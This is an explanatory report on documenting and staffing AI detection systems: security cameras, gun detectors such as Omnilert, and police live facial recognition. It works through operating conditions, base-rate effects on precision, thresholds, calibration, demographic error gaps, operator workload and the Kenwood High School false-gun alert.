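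Testing every combination is rarely practical, since seven factors with three levels each produce 2,187 combinations. A tester can cover every pair of levels with as few as 18 well-chosen arrangements, then add the combinations of three or more levels that the site's staff expect to be difficult. Each arrangement still needs enough clips to produce a meaningful result.

### Factors, domains and contracts

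The "factors" section of a model card shows gaps in the testing, but it doesn't have to specify when to stop relying on the system. A reader who finds a 30% hit rate for rainy nights still has to decide whether that is good enough.

Makers of automated vehicles start by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend a driving system to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) groups the domain's elements into stationary ones such as road type, transient ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the concept to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026).

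The operational design domain also has regulatory force. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An earlier draft required manufacturers to describe the domain, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a standard under which the manufacturer supplies the domain and whoever operates the machine must keep it inside that domain. This division of responsibility would suit a control room, provided its staff can recognise the domain's boundary.

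A system's domain is the range of conditions its makers designed it for, which may be wider than what it learned to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but the detector may fail on a European sign that it never properly learned, even though that sign is inside the domain. Operators therefore can't count on good performance within the domain unless the provider also publishes results from across it.

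A contract links the conditions of use to an expected result. According to Arnold and colleagues, Gong and colleagues proposed in 2023 to extend model cards with preconditions, which must hold before anyone uses the model, and postconditions, which describe the expected outcome. For a camera, a contract might state that the system will find at least 90 of every 100 people if the light is at least 8 lux, there is no rain and each person stays in view for two seconds.

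| Format | What it could state for a perimeter camera | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Factors section | 80% found at night, 80% in rain, 30% in both | Where acceptable performance ends |
| Operational design domain | For use in dry weather with at least 8 lux | How well the system works inside the boundary |
| Contract | At least 90% found if it is dry and the light is at least 8 lux | What happens when a precondition fails |

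The contract is the most useful to a deployer because staff can test it, but they need enough trials. A system that truly finds 90% of people would still find 42 or fewer in 50 trials (84% or less) about one time in eight. The contract also doesn't cover rain, so the deployer still needs wet-weather results, like those in a factors section, to plan what staff should do.

### How discarded images raise the score

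A provider can also narrow the conditions by leaving difficult images out of the calculation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a guidance document still in draft. Two hypothetical devices, A and B, look for a skin disease in phone photographs. They use the same diagnostic model, but A has a stricter quality check and discards more photographs as too poor to analyse. Some of the discarded photographs may be clear pictures of difficult cases, so A can appear more accurate than B without being any better at diagnosis.

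The FDA gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate the size of the effect. Of 1,000 photographs of people who have the disease, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The model finds the disease in 95% of the easy photographs and 50% of the hard ones. Each device discards only hard photographs.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs discarded | 160 | 40 |
| Photographs analysed | 840 | 960 |
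| Cases found | 780 | 840 |
| Hit rate among photographs analysed | 93% | 87.5% |
| Hit rate if every discarded photograph counts as a miss | 78% | 84% |

Device A has the better advertised score but finds 60 fewer cases. The FDA's draft recommends checking what share of cases the quality check discards, and repeating the analysis on the worst-case assumption that the model would have failed on all the discarded cases. The last row of the table shows the results under that assumption, which reverses the ranking.

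The same calculation applies to cameras and face searches. A provider that tests a gun detector only on well-lit, unobstructed guns has left out the hard images. A face recognition system that rejects blurred pictures may have excellent results on the rest. Discarding poor images can be the right design, since a bad face match could lead police to the wrong person, but somebody has to deal with the rejected images. A patient who gets no result can take another photograph or see a doctor, but an operator who gets no alert will probably assume the fence is clear unless the system shows that it could not analyse the picture.

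### The Pelco camera label

Pelco's *AI Label* is a short public document about the AI in the company's security cameras. Pelco belongs to Motorola Solutions, which modeled its AI labels on the nutrition labels on food. The label lists the AI's purposes, including object detection, tracking and tamper detection, and its description mentions firearm detection. According to the label, the AI processes video and audio and combines Pelco's own models with other companies' models. The label also states that Pelco did not train the AI on customers' data, and that customers own their data and decide how long to keep it.

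With this information, a buyer could answer some of the public's questions about privacy, and an operator could learn that the product may be analysing sound as well as pictures. But the label contains no error rates, distances, light levels or known weaknesses, so it can't help an operator decide whether to believe an alert at dusk, or whether the absence of an alert means that nobody is there. The omission is part of the label's design, since Motorola Solutions' *AI labels* explains every field and none concerns performance or operating conditions.

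Pelco had already published much of the missing information in its 2023 guide for installers, including limits on light, angle and crowding. The guide also shows why a single label cannot cover the whole range. Pelco's fisheye camera, for example, detects people but not vehicles and has a blind spot in the middle 20% of its view. According to notes left in the label's PDF, Pelco writes labels for product categories instead of individual products. The product director's entry in the PDF's approval table is blank, so a reader can't be sure the review was complete.

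According to the label, the customer determines the final configuration. This is fair, since Pelco does not choose where a school mounts its cameras, but it leaves the deployer to record the conditions at each camera.

### A conditions table for one camera

For example, before relying on a warehouse's perimeter camera, the deployer asks staff to walk along the fence 50 times in each of several conditions and counts how often the camera detects them. The results below are invented, but most of the conditions come from Pelco's guide. Each row lists what the operator should look for and what to do about it.

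| Condition | People found | Sign on shift | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, at least 8 lux, one person walking upright | 46 of 50 | The far marker post is clear | Check alerts in the normal way |
| Less than 8 lux | 31 of 50 | A floodlight is out, or the far post has faded into the dark | Report the light; send a patrol every 30 minutes |
| Rain or fog | 34 of 50 | The far post looks blurred | Turn on the fence sensor |
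| Headlights on a wet road at night | 12 of 50 | Glare hides the gate | Watch the gate on the side camera until the vehicle has gone |
| Crowding | 27 of 50 | People overlap at the gate during a shift change | Send a guard to the gate |
| Snow | Not tested | Snow covers the ground by the fence | Patrol as if the camera had no detector |
| Camera away from its home position | Detection unsupported | The word "home" is missing from the screen | Return the camera, or keep watching the picture |

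Operators can't judge 8 lux by eye, so the deployer has to translate that threshold into something they can see. An installer could measure the light along the fence at dusk and note which marker post disappears from the picture when the level falls below 8 lux. The FDA's draft recommends giving users information when they need it and warns that disclosing a serious risk may not be enough to control it. A row that only told staff "detection is less reliable in fog" would leave them to work out what to do.

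Most of the actions concern what to do when there is no alert. An alert in fog still needs checking, but the absence of an alert is much weaker evidence that the fence is clear in fog than in dry weather. If conditions on most nights match the lower rows of the table, the deployer also has to consider withdrawing the camera.

Some conditions that make detection less reliable give the operator no warning. A camera may have trouble detecting a crawling intruder, for example, and the operator won't know that anyone is there. The same problem arises in the blind spot directly below a camera, for which Pelco recommends overlapping views. These risks need a permanent measure, such as a second camera or an always-on fence sensor, because the operator wouldn't know when to follow an instruction.

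### Conditions that nobody foresaw

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental, since developers often turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain. Engineers would have less need for a model that learns from examples if they could write down everything that distinguishes a gun from other objects on camera.

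The objection holds for objects, since a deployer can't list every one that resembles a gun. It is weaker for surrounding conditions such as the light at a fence, which a deployer can measure. The same paper points out that engineers can still set limits on things like position, speed and weather for the system as a whole.

It also helps to state what the system needs instead of listing everything that might go wrong. A rule that the far marker post must be clearly visible covers smoke, a dirty lens, a spider's web and causes nobody thought of, all of which a rule against using the detector in fog would miss. A strict rule will sometimes send a patrol when the detector would have worked, but for a warehouse that is probably less harmful than missing an intruder.

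Software could check some conditions continuously. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* proposes using models that interpret both images and language to recognise when a vehicle's surroundings no longer match the conditions it was designed for. For a fence, a light sensor would be a simpler monitor. Such monitors also make errors, which the provider should test for and report.

None of this would have caught the crisp packet mistake at Kenwood. The packet was an ordinary object in a place where the detector was meant to work, and only a person looking at the image recognised the mistake. For such failures, the deployer needs human checks and a record of unexpected errors. According to Sidley, the draft UN rules for automated vehicles required manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, investigate safety-relevant events and learn from them. A control room can do the same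 on a small scale by adding a row to its table when a miss or false alert reveals a new condition. Someone has to merge rows that share a sign and an action, or the table will become too long to use on shift.

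## What do the published error rates mean for an alert at one site?

An operator can't work out precision from a published hit rate and false alert rate alone, even at a site that matches the tested conditions, because precision also depends on how common real cases are. In a face search, precision depends on how many photographs the system searches as well.

Live facial recognition is a good example because police forces publish their counts. Cameras film people in a street, and software compares each face with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. The software alerts an officer to any match above the threshold.

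### From error rates to precision

Suppose 20,000 people walk past the cameras in a shift and 4 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 80% of listed people and raises one false alert for every 5,000 others. On average, it will produce 3.2 true alerts (80% of 4) and about 4 false ones (19,996 divided by 5,000), so about 44% of alerts are correct (3.2 of 7.2). If a tenth as many listed people pass, an average of 0.4 per shift, true alerts fall to 0.32 and false alerts stay at about 4. Only about 7% of alerts are then correct, although the system's error rates haven't changed.

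The general formula uses the hit rate h, the false alert rate a, and the base rate b, which is the share of passers-by who are real cases:

precision = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × a)

A shorter calculation separates the provider's figures from the site's. Dividing the hit rate by the false alert rate gives 0.8 ÷ 0.0002 = 4,000, so an alert multiplies the odds that someone is on the list by 4,000. The provider can measure this multiplier, but the deployer has to estimate the starting odds. Here they are about 1 to 5,000, so an alert raises them to 4,000 to 5,000, which is again a probability of 44%.

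Results from deployments vary widely. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. That is a false alert rate of about 1 in 330,000 and a precision of zero. The first four deployments in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) produced 33 alerts from about 61,000 faces, and the force recorded none as false. The two forces may have used different thresholds and watchlists, so the base rate may not fully explain the difference.

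A deployer can estimate its base rate by dividing its true alerts by the hit rate, then dividing the result by the number of faces scanned. One of those London deployments, in Ilford, had 12 true alerts among 18,285 faces. If the system recognises 80% of listed people, about 15 of them walked past, or 1 in 1,200 faces. The base rate can change from week to week at the same site. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* shows 11 alerts from 34,400 faces in the city centre on 29 December 2025 and 8 from 7,397 a week later, about three times as many per face. The watchlists were similar in length, and neither day had a false alert.

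Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts in 1,380,882 scans, an error rate of 0.00065%, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. The 0.00065% figure is a valid rate of false alerts per scan, not the share of alerts that were wrong. Police credited the alerts with 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If those were 278 separate correct alerts, then 9 of 287 alerts were wrong, or about 3%. That is a good result, though nearly 5,000 times the published rate.

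### How a longer watchlist adds false alerts

Let f be the chance that the system falsely matches a face with one photograph of somebody else. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false match in N comparisons is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when N × f is small.

With f at one in ten million, a list of 2,000 photographs gives a false alert for 1 person in 5,000, or about 4 among 20,000 passers-by. A list of 20,000 gives about 40 false alerts. If 4 listed people still walk past, precision falls from 44% to 7%. But if the people added are as likely to walk past as those already listed, 40 listed people walk past, true alerts rise to 32 and precision stays at 44%. A force can lengthen its list without losing precision only if it adds people who are likely to be in the area.

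*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software then used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At the default threshold, the estimated false alert rate was 1 in 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 photographs and 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Either figure would mislead a deployer who didn't know the length of the watchlist.

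The formula doesn't suit every product. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that some algorithms adjust each score according to the other photographs in the database, and others search an index instead of comparing the face with every entry. Some algorithms keep their false alert rate roughly constant as the database grows. A deployer should ask for results measured on a list as long as its own.

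### Raising and lowering the threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives results for a live system at several thresholds. The test used recordings from 2022, when 401 volunteers made about 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory compared the recordings with about 180,000 photographs, then divided the false alert rates by ten to estimate the rates for a watchlist of 18,000. The last two columns of the table below apply its figures to the example of 20,000 passers-by, 4 of whom are on the watchlist.

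| Threshold | Hit rate | False alert rate | False alerts per shift | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 24 | 13% |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 11 | 26% |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 78% |
| 63 | 83% | None in the test | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removes 23 of the 24 false alerts, but the system then misses 7 more of every 100 listed people. Most police forces would probably accept that trade, though one looking for a suspected bomber might not. The National Physical Laboratory also cites police guidance that suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 people. A system with an 80% hit rate that only just met this limit would raise 20 false alerts in the example, and only 14% of its alerts would be correct, so a limit on the false alert rate alone can leave most alerts wrong.

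The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64 in its January 2026 deployments. In Mansfield's test, the NEC software produced no false alerts at 0.64, but its hit rate was 79%, down from 85% at 0.60 with the same face-detection settings. If the force's current software behaves similarly, it avoids false alerts but misses about one listed person in five. A threshold of 0.64 in one product is not comparable to 0.64 in another, and NIST warns that the meaning of a threshold often changes between versions of the same algorithm. A deployer therefore needs new test results after an update.

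Detectives who search a database with a still picture often use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, even if the person isn't in the database. In that case all eight are wrong, so the false alert rate for searches of this kind is 100% when the person is absent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, who was jailed for 17 months for an assault he did not commit. Police had searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested him without corroborating evidence.

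### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance

A similarity score is one algorithm's measure of how alike two faces are. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns against reading any of these scores as a probability. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, compared different algorithms' scores for photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A score of 0.41 was a strong match for a 2025 algorithm, while 0.56 was a failed match for one from 2014.

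Some systems present their score as a probability. Such a score is calibrated if about 90% of the alerts that score 0.9 are correct, about 60% of those that score 0.6, and so on. A score can be calibrated in the provider's test but badly wrong at a site with a different base rate. Suppose a weapon detector's score of 0.9 is accurate in a test where one clip in ten contains a weapon. The odds of a weapon are 1 to 9 before the alert and 9 to 1 after it, so an alert with this score multiplies the odds by 81. At a school where one clip in 1,000 contains a weapon, the same score raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 81 to 999, which is a chance of about 7.5%.

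To check calibration, staff record the score of each alert and what they later established, then group the alerts by score. These results are invented:

| Score | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The scores in this example can be used to rank alerts, since alerts with higher scores are correct more often, but they are too high to use as probabilities. The deployer could show operators the last column instead of the score. It should also show how uncertain those figures are, because 15 correct alerts out of 20 are compatible with a true share from about 53% to 89%.

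The check only works if staff determine whether a match is correct without relying on the score. An officer who assumes a high-scoring match is right may confirm it too easily, which would make the system look better calibrated than it is.

### What a test with no errors can establish

If a test finds no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is because the chance of seeing no errors when the true rate is p is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

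The Corsight software raised no false alerts at threshold 63 in about 4,000 walks. By the rule of three, the true rate with a watchlist of 180,000 photographs could be as high as 3 in 4,000, which scales to about 1 in 13,000 for a watchlist of 18,000. In the example, that would mean up to 1.5 false alerts per shift and a precision as low as 69%.

Even this overstates the certainty, because the walks were not independent. Each volunteer made about ten walks, and someone who resembles a person on the watchlist is likely to set off the system repeatedly. All seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people. A cautious analyst might count the 401 volunteers instead of their walks, which gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300, or 15 false alerts per shift. Precision could then be as low as 18%. Testing more people would narrow this range much more than having the same people walk past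 again.

The rule also applies to records of live use. The four London deployments produced 33 alerts, none recorded as false, but as many as 9% of alerts could be false in the long run. British Transport Police scanned 330,000 faces without a true alert, so the true alert rate is probably below 1 in 110,000. If its system recognises 80% of listed people, fewer than 1 passer-by in 88,000 was on its list. The estimate for Ilford was more than 70 times as high.

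### NIST's results and the differences between groups

NIST runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, using photographs that the algorithms' developers can't see. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* describes an earlier round in which the most accurate algorithm missed 0.12% of people when searching 12 million police photographs, with a false alert rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 20,000 passers-by would set off 60 false alerts. But the database was 600 times as long as a watchlist of 20,000, and if the watchlist formula holds for that algorithm, its false alert rate on the shorter list would be about 1 in 200,000.

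The technology has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest search tests and made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. Grother, who works at NIST, expects a recent leading algorithm to succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, and the new one is reasonably good and hasn't been manipulated. Twins, covered faces and differences between groups remain exceptions.

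Those differences are largest for false matches. In NIST's 2025 results, one algorithm produced false alerts for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to make a mistake but explains only a small part of the difference. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a buyer needs the results for the algorithm in the product.

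Better cameras will not necessarily solve this. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that image quality strongly affects misses, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin, but that false match rates differ between groups even in good photographs. One cause of that difference is training data with too few people from a group.

British tests have also found large differences between groups. In searches of the Police National Database, the National Physical Laboratory found false alert rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. In the laboratory's Corsight test at threshold 50, the estimated false alert rate with 18,000 photographs was about 1 in 375 for Black women and 1 in 1,900 for all volunteers. If 1 person in 5,000 in each group is on the watchlist, about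 26% of all alerts would be correct, but only about 6% of alerts about Black women would be. The estimate for Black women is very uncertain because it is based on few people, but an operator would want to know about a difference that large. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false alert rate.

Small samples can also make a difference look less certain than it is. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Metropolitan Police reported that eight of ten false alerts involved Black people and called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was so small. Its significance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten about 5% of the time. If 30% were Black, that would happen about 0.2% of the time, so the result would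 be strong evidence of a real difference. That difference could come from the algorithm or the make-up of the watchlist.

### From test photographs to the street

NIST mostly tests still photographs, including police portraits, visa pictures and images from border desks. Mansfield's study shows how much the setting matters. It tested the same matching algorithm on still pictures and street video, using the same volunteers and stored photographs. The software put the right person first in every search with a still picture. On the video, it recognised 89% of listed people at the default threshold.

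Crowds lowered the hit rate from 91% when 70 people or fewer walked towards the camera each minute to 85% when more did. On the busiest day, it was 77% for people shorter than 170 cm and 91% for taller people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of the shorter people.

Real deployments may be harder still. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the walks, while a police photograph may be years old. The testers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones, and every test day was bright and sunny. In Cardiff the heat broke the cameras, and the replacement initially recognised far fewer people. The testers adjusted the software's settings and reran the recording, but in a real deployment the suspect would already have walked past.

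Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that a picture of 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a photograph of someone else. A deployer that wants to use low-quality footage therefore needs both error rates for footage of that quality.

### The figures to print

A document for a particular site should give the results at the threshold, watchlist length and software version in use there. Suppose a provider tests the system from the first example with 400 listed volunteers and 100,000 other people, each of whom walks past once. The system recognises 320 of the volunteers and raises 20 false alerts. The hit rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 84%. The false alert rate is 1 in 5,000, with an interval from about 1 in 8,200 to 1 in 3,200. For a shift with 20,000 passers-by, the document could print:

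| Listed people who pass | Alerts expected | Precision | Range given the test's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (1 in 50,000) | 4.3 | 7% | 5% to 12% |
| 4 (1 in 5,000) | 7.2 | 44% | 33% to 58% |
| 40 (1 in 500) | 36 | 89% | 83% to 93% |

Each range in the last column is calculated from the worst ends of both intervals and then from the best ends, so it is slightly wider than a 95% interval. The provider can calculate every row but can't know which one applies. The deployer can use its own records to choose a row, mark that row for the operators, and check the choice as confirmed alerts accumulate. If error rates clearly differ between groups, each group needs its own table.

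The document should also explain how much the number of false alerts can vary by chance. With an average of four false alerts per shift, about one shift in 20 will have eight or more, even if the system, the crowd and the watchlist have not changed. About one shift in 50 will have none.

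## How many people, with what training, does the system need?

The hit rates and false alert rates that providers publish usually describe the software alone. Results at a site also depend on how many people are on duty to check alerts, how long each check takes, and whether their decisions reach everyone who needs them. A model card that omits staffing therefore doesn't describe the whole system in use.

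Suppose a detector flags 90% of visible weapons, and operators correctly confirm 95% of the real weapons they review. If they review every alert in time, the whole system catches about 86% of weapons. If they are so busy that they review only 60% of alerts in time, it catches about 51%, even though the software and model card are the same.

Staff also remove false alerts. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports figures from Maryland's education inspector general on Omnilert, the gun detector in Baltimore County's schools. The company's monitoring service, which includes human reviewers, filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools required a call to police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than 4 would need police. Some of the other forwarded alerts were not mistakes, because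 they involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A school system that bought the software without the monitoring could have 25 times as many alerts to check. Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year for that service.

### From alerts per hour to people on the payroll

If a control room gets 120 alerts an hour and each takes 45 seconds to check, the checks take 1.5 hours of work every hour, so one operator can't keep up. Two operators would each spend 75% of their time on checks, a share known as their occupancy, leaving 25% for phone calls, notes and everything else.

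A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat occupied day and night takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, and two seats take 8.4. If leave, sickness and training reduce each person's working year to 1,700 hours, those numbers rise to about 5.2 and 10.3.

The provider can't do this calculation alone, because the number of alerts depends on the site and its threshold. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Corsight software, lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 multiplied the false alerts by 24. A manager who changes the threshold may therefore need to adjust the rota.

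### Waiting time when alerts arrive in bursts

If the 120 alerts arrived exactly 30 seconds apart and every check took 45 seconds, one of the two operators would always be free and no alert would wait. Real alerts arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random and the checking times vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait with two operators:

average wait = s × u² ÷ (1 − u²)

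Here s is the average checking time and u is the occupancy. When s is 45 seconds and u is 75%, the average wait is 58 seconds. The table also shows the effect of slower checks or more operators, still at 120 alerts an hour.

| Operators | Average check | Occupancy | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 seconds | 75% | 58 seconds | 46% |
| 2 | 54 seconds | 90% | 3 minutes 50 seconds | 76% |
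| 3 | 45 seconds | 50% | 7 seconds | 9% |
| 4 | 45 seconds | 38% | 1 second | 1% |

Adding nine seconds to each check quadruples the average wait. To start 95% of its checks within 30 seconds, a site needs four operators, even though the work would fill only one and a half operators' time.

Alerts wait longer when they arrive in bursts than when they arrive at random. Suppose 30 of the hour's alerts arrive together as students leave school. Two operators need more than 11 minutes to clear them, and the last alert waits 10.5 minutes. If the other 90 alerts keep arriving at a steady rate, the backlog lasts about 26 minutes. A warehouse might accept these waits, but they are too long for a school shooting. The student at Antioch High School fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A school could show operators the most likely weapons first, but it would still need enough staff for its busiest 15 minutes,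 and it can't work out that number from the hourly average.

### Attention over a shift

Extra staff shorten the queue, but each person then spends more of the shift waiting for something to happen. Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long period, matters most when real cases are very rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large security operations centre, where analysts watch a network for attacks. Only about 0.01% of its daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, an analyst who checked 500 alerts a shift would see a real one about once in 20 shifts.

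Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications and did not survey analysts themselves. They define alert fatigue using three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. Fatigue begins when at least one of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. A control room can measure these quantities, but the definition doesn't establish how quickly accuracy falls. On that question, they cite analysts' own descriptions of making worse decisions under a stream of false alerts. Analysts also cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or by skimming the queue for high severity scores, which can let a real attack through.

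Complacency is the opposite problem, in which people stop checking a system because it is usually right. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency is stronger when people have several tasks and when a system's reliability stays constant, according to *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026). An operator who also answers phones and opens doors may therefore check a reliable detector less carefully than they would with nothing else to do, an effect that a load calculation based only on alerts leaves out.

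Conklin and colleagues also cite figures on the number of alerts. Vectra AI, a security vendor, reported in 2023 that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false. Even at 45 seconds each, that many alerts would take 56 hours of work a day. Hospital studies have found that 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid, and that intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. Frequent false alarms measurably slowed hospital responses to real events.

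Software can reduce the load. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ban and others in which a new screening system cut false positives in a company's logs by 53%. A similar cut would reduce 120 mostly false alerts an hour to about 56, which would take 0.7 hours of work. But Ban and others did not follow the system over time, and a filter can hide a real attack. Only a small share of the studies in the survey tested a system in a working security centre.

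Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the operator's workload to their circumstances. Their example is a submarine technician who monitors the boat's computer network while running its combat systems. Software would estimate how busy the crew is from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of vessels nearby and its recent manoeuvres. When the crew was busy, the software would handle more of the low-value alerts itself. They recognise that the technician could get into the habit of approving whatever is left, so they would keep every alert the technician doesn't see for later audit and regularly require human reviews.

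They have not tested the idea. They call its central claim, that a crew's surroundings predict how well people review alerts, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| About 0.01% of alerts had a link to a true attack | Measurement at one large centre |
| Screening cut false positives by 53% | Study of a company's logs, with no long-term follow-up |
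| Security teams could not deal with 67% of alerts | A vendor's published figures |
| Analysts' decisions get worse under many false alerts | Analysts' own descriptions |
| Operator load can be estimated from the surroundings | Proposal, not yet tested |

None of this sets a maximum number of hours at the screen, but a control room can look for its own limit by running seeded tests and comparing results from the first and last hours of a shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 75%, it would need about 100 tests for each of those hours. A small site would take months to collect that many, so it may have to start with a cautious limit and revise it.

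### When two people must confirm a face match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a minimum number of people for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may take an action or decision based on the system's identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's recitals add that the two can come from different organisations, that one can be the person using the system, and that an automatic log of both checks could be sufficient.

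The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police are among the main users of this technology, so in some countries the rule may not apply to the forces for which it matters most. The general oversight duty in the European Commission's text of Article 26 still applies to those forces. The two-person rule also does not cover gun detectors.

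A second check doesn't have to double the work. If the 120 alerts an hour were face matches and the first reviewer rejected 90% of them, only the remaining 12 would need a second check. The total work each hour would rise from 1.5 to 1.65 hours. With two operators, however, the average wait would rise from 58 seconds to about 96.

The benefit depends on the two reviewers working separately. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and they work independently, both will confirm only 1%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and copies it half the time, the figure is 5.5%. Requiring two confirmations also rejects more true matches. If each reviewer confirms 95% of true matches, two independent reviewers will both confirm only about 90%.

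### Who reviewed the Kenwood alert

At Kenwood High School in October 2025, people reviewed the image twice before anyone called the police. Omnilert's monitoring team reviewed it first. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the team had seen an image of what appeared to be a firearm, and the team forwarded the alert to the schools and police.

Three officials then reviewed the alert and cancelled it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), they were the school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a schools facilitator with the county police. The update describes only this second review and doesn't mention that the vendor's staff had already let the mistake through.

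The decision was correct, but the communication afterward failed. The Baltimore Banner reported that the inspector general found 15 people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The school system intended notifications to staff outside its safety department, including the principal, for awareness only. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. On a phone, doing this could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

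Information was also lost on the way to the police. The first officer arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", and those words don't indicate that the source was software or that three officials had already rejected its alert. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

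Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, alleges on its *Omnilert Litigation* page that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot without checking that the alert was still active. The complaint also alleges that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun*).

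That last allegation seems too strong, because a procedure existed and the safety officials followed it. It is less certain whether the principal had learned it. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but they could not verify this because they received no attendance logs. They also found that the school system had provided no individual training. It has since retrained all its administrators.

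Even after retraining, one person who misses one message can still set off an armed response. Suppose each recipient of a cancelled alert has a 1% chance of missing the cancellation and calling police. The chance that at least one does so is about 3% with three recipients and about 14% with 15. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts and have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages.

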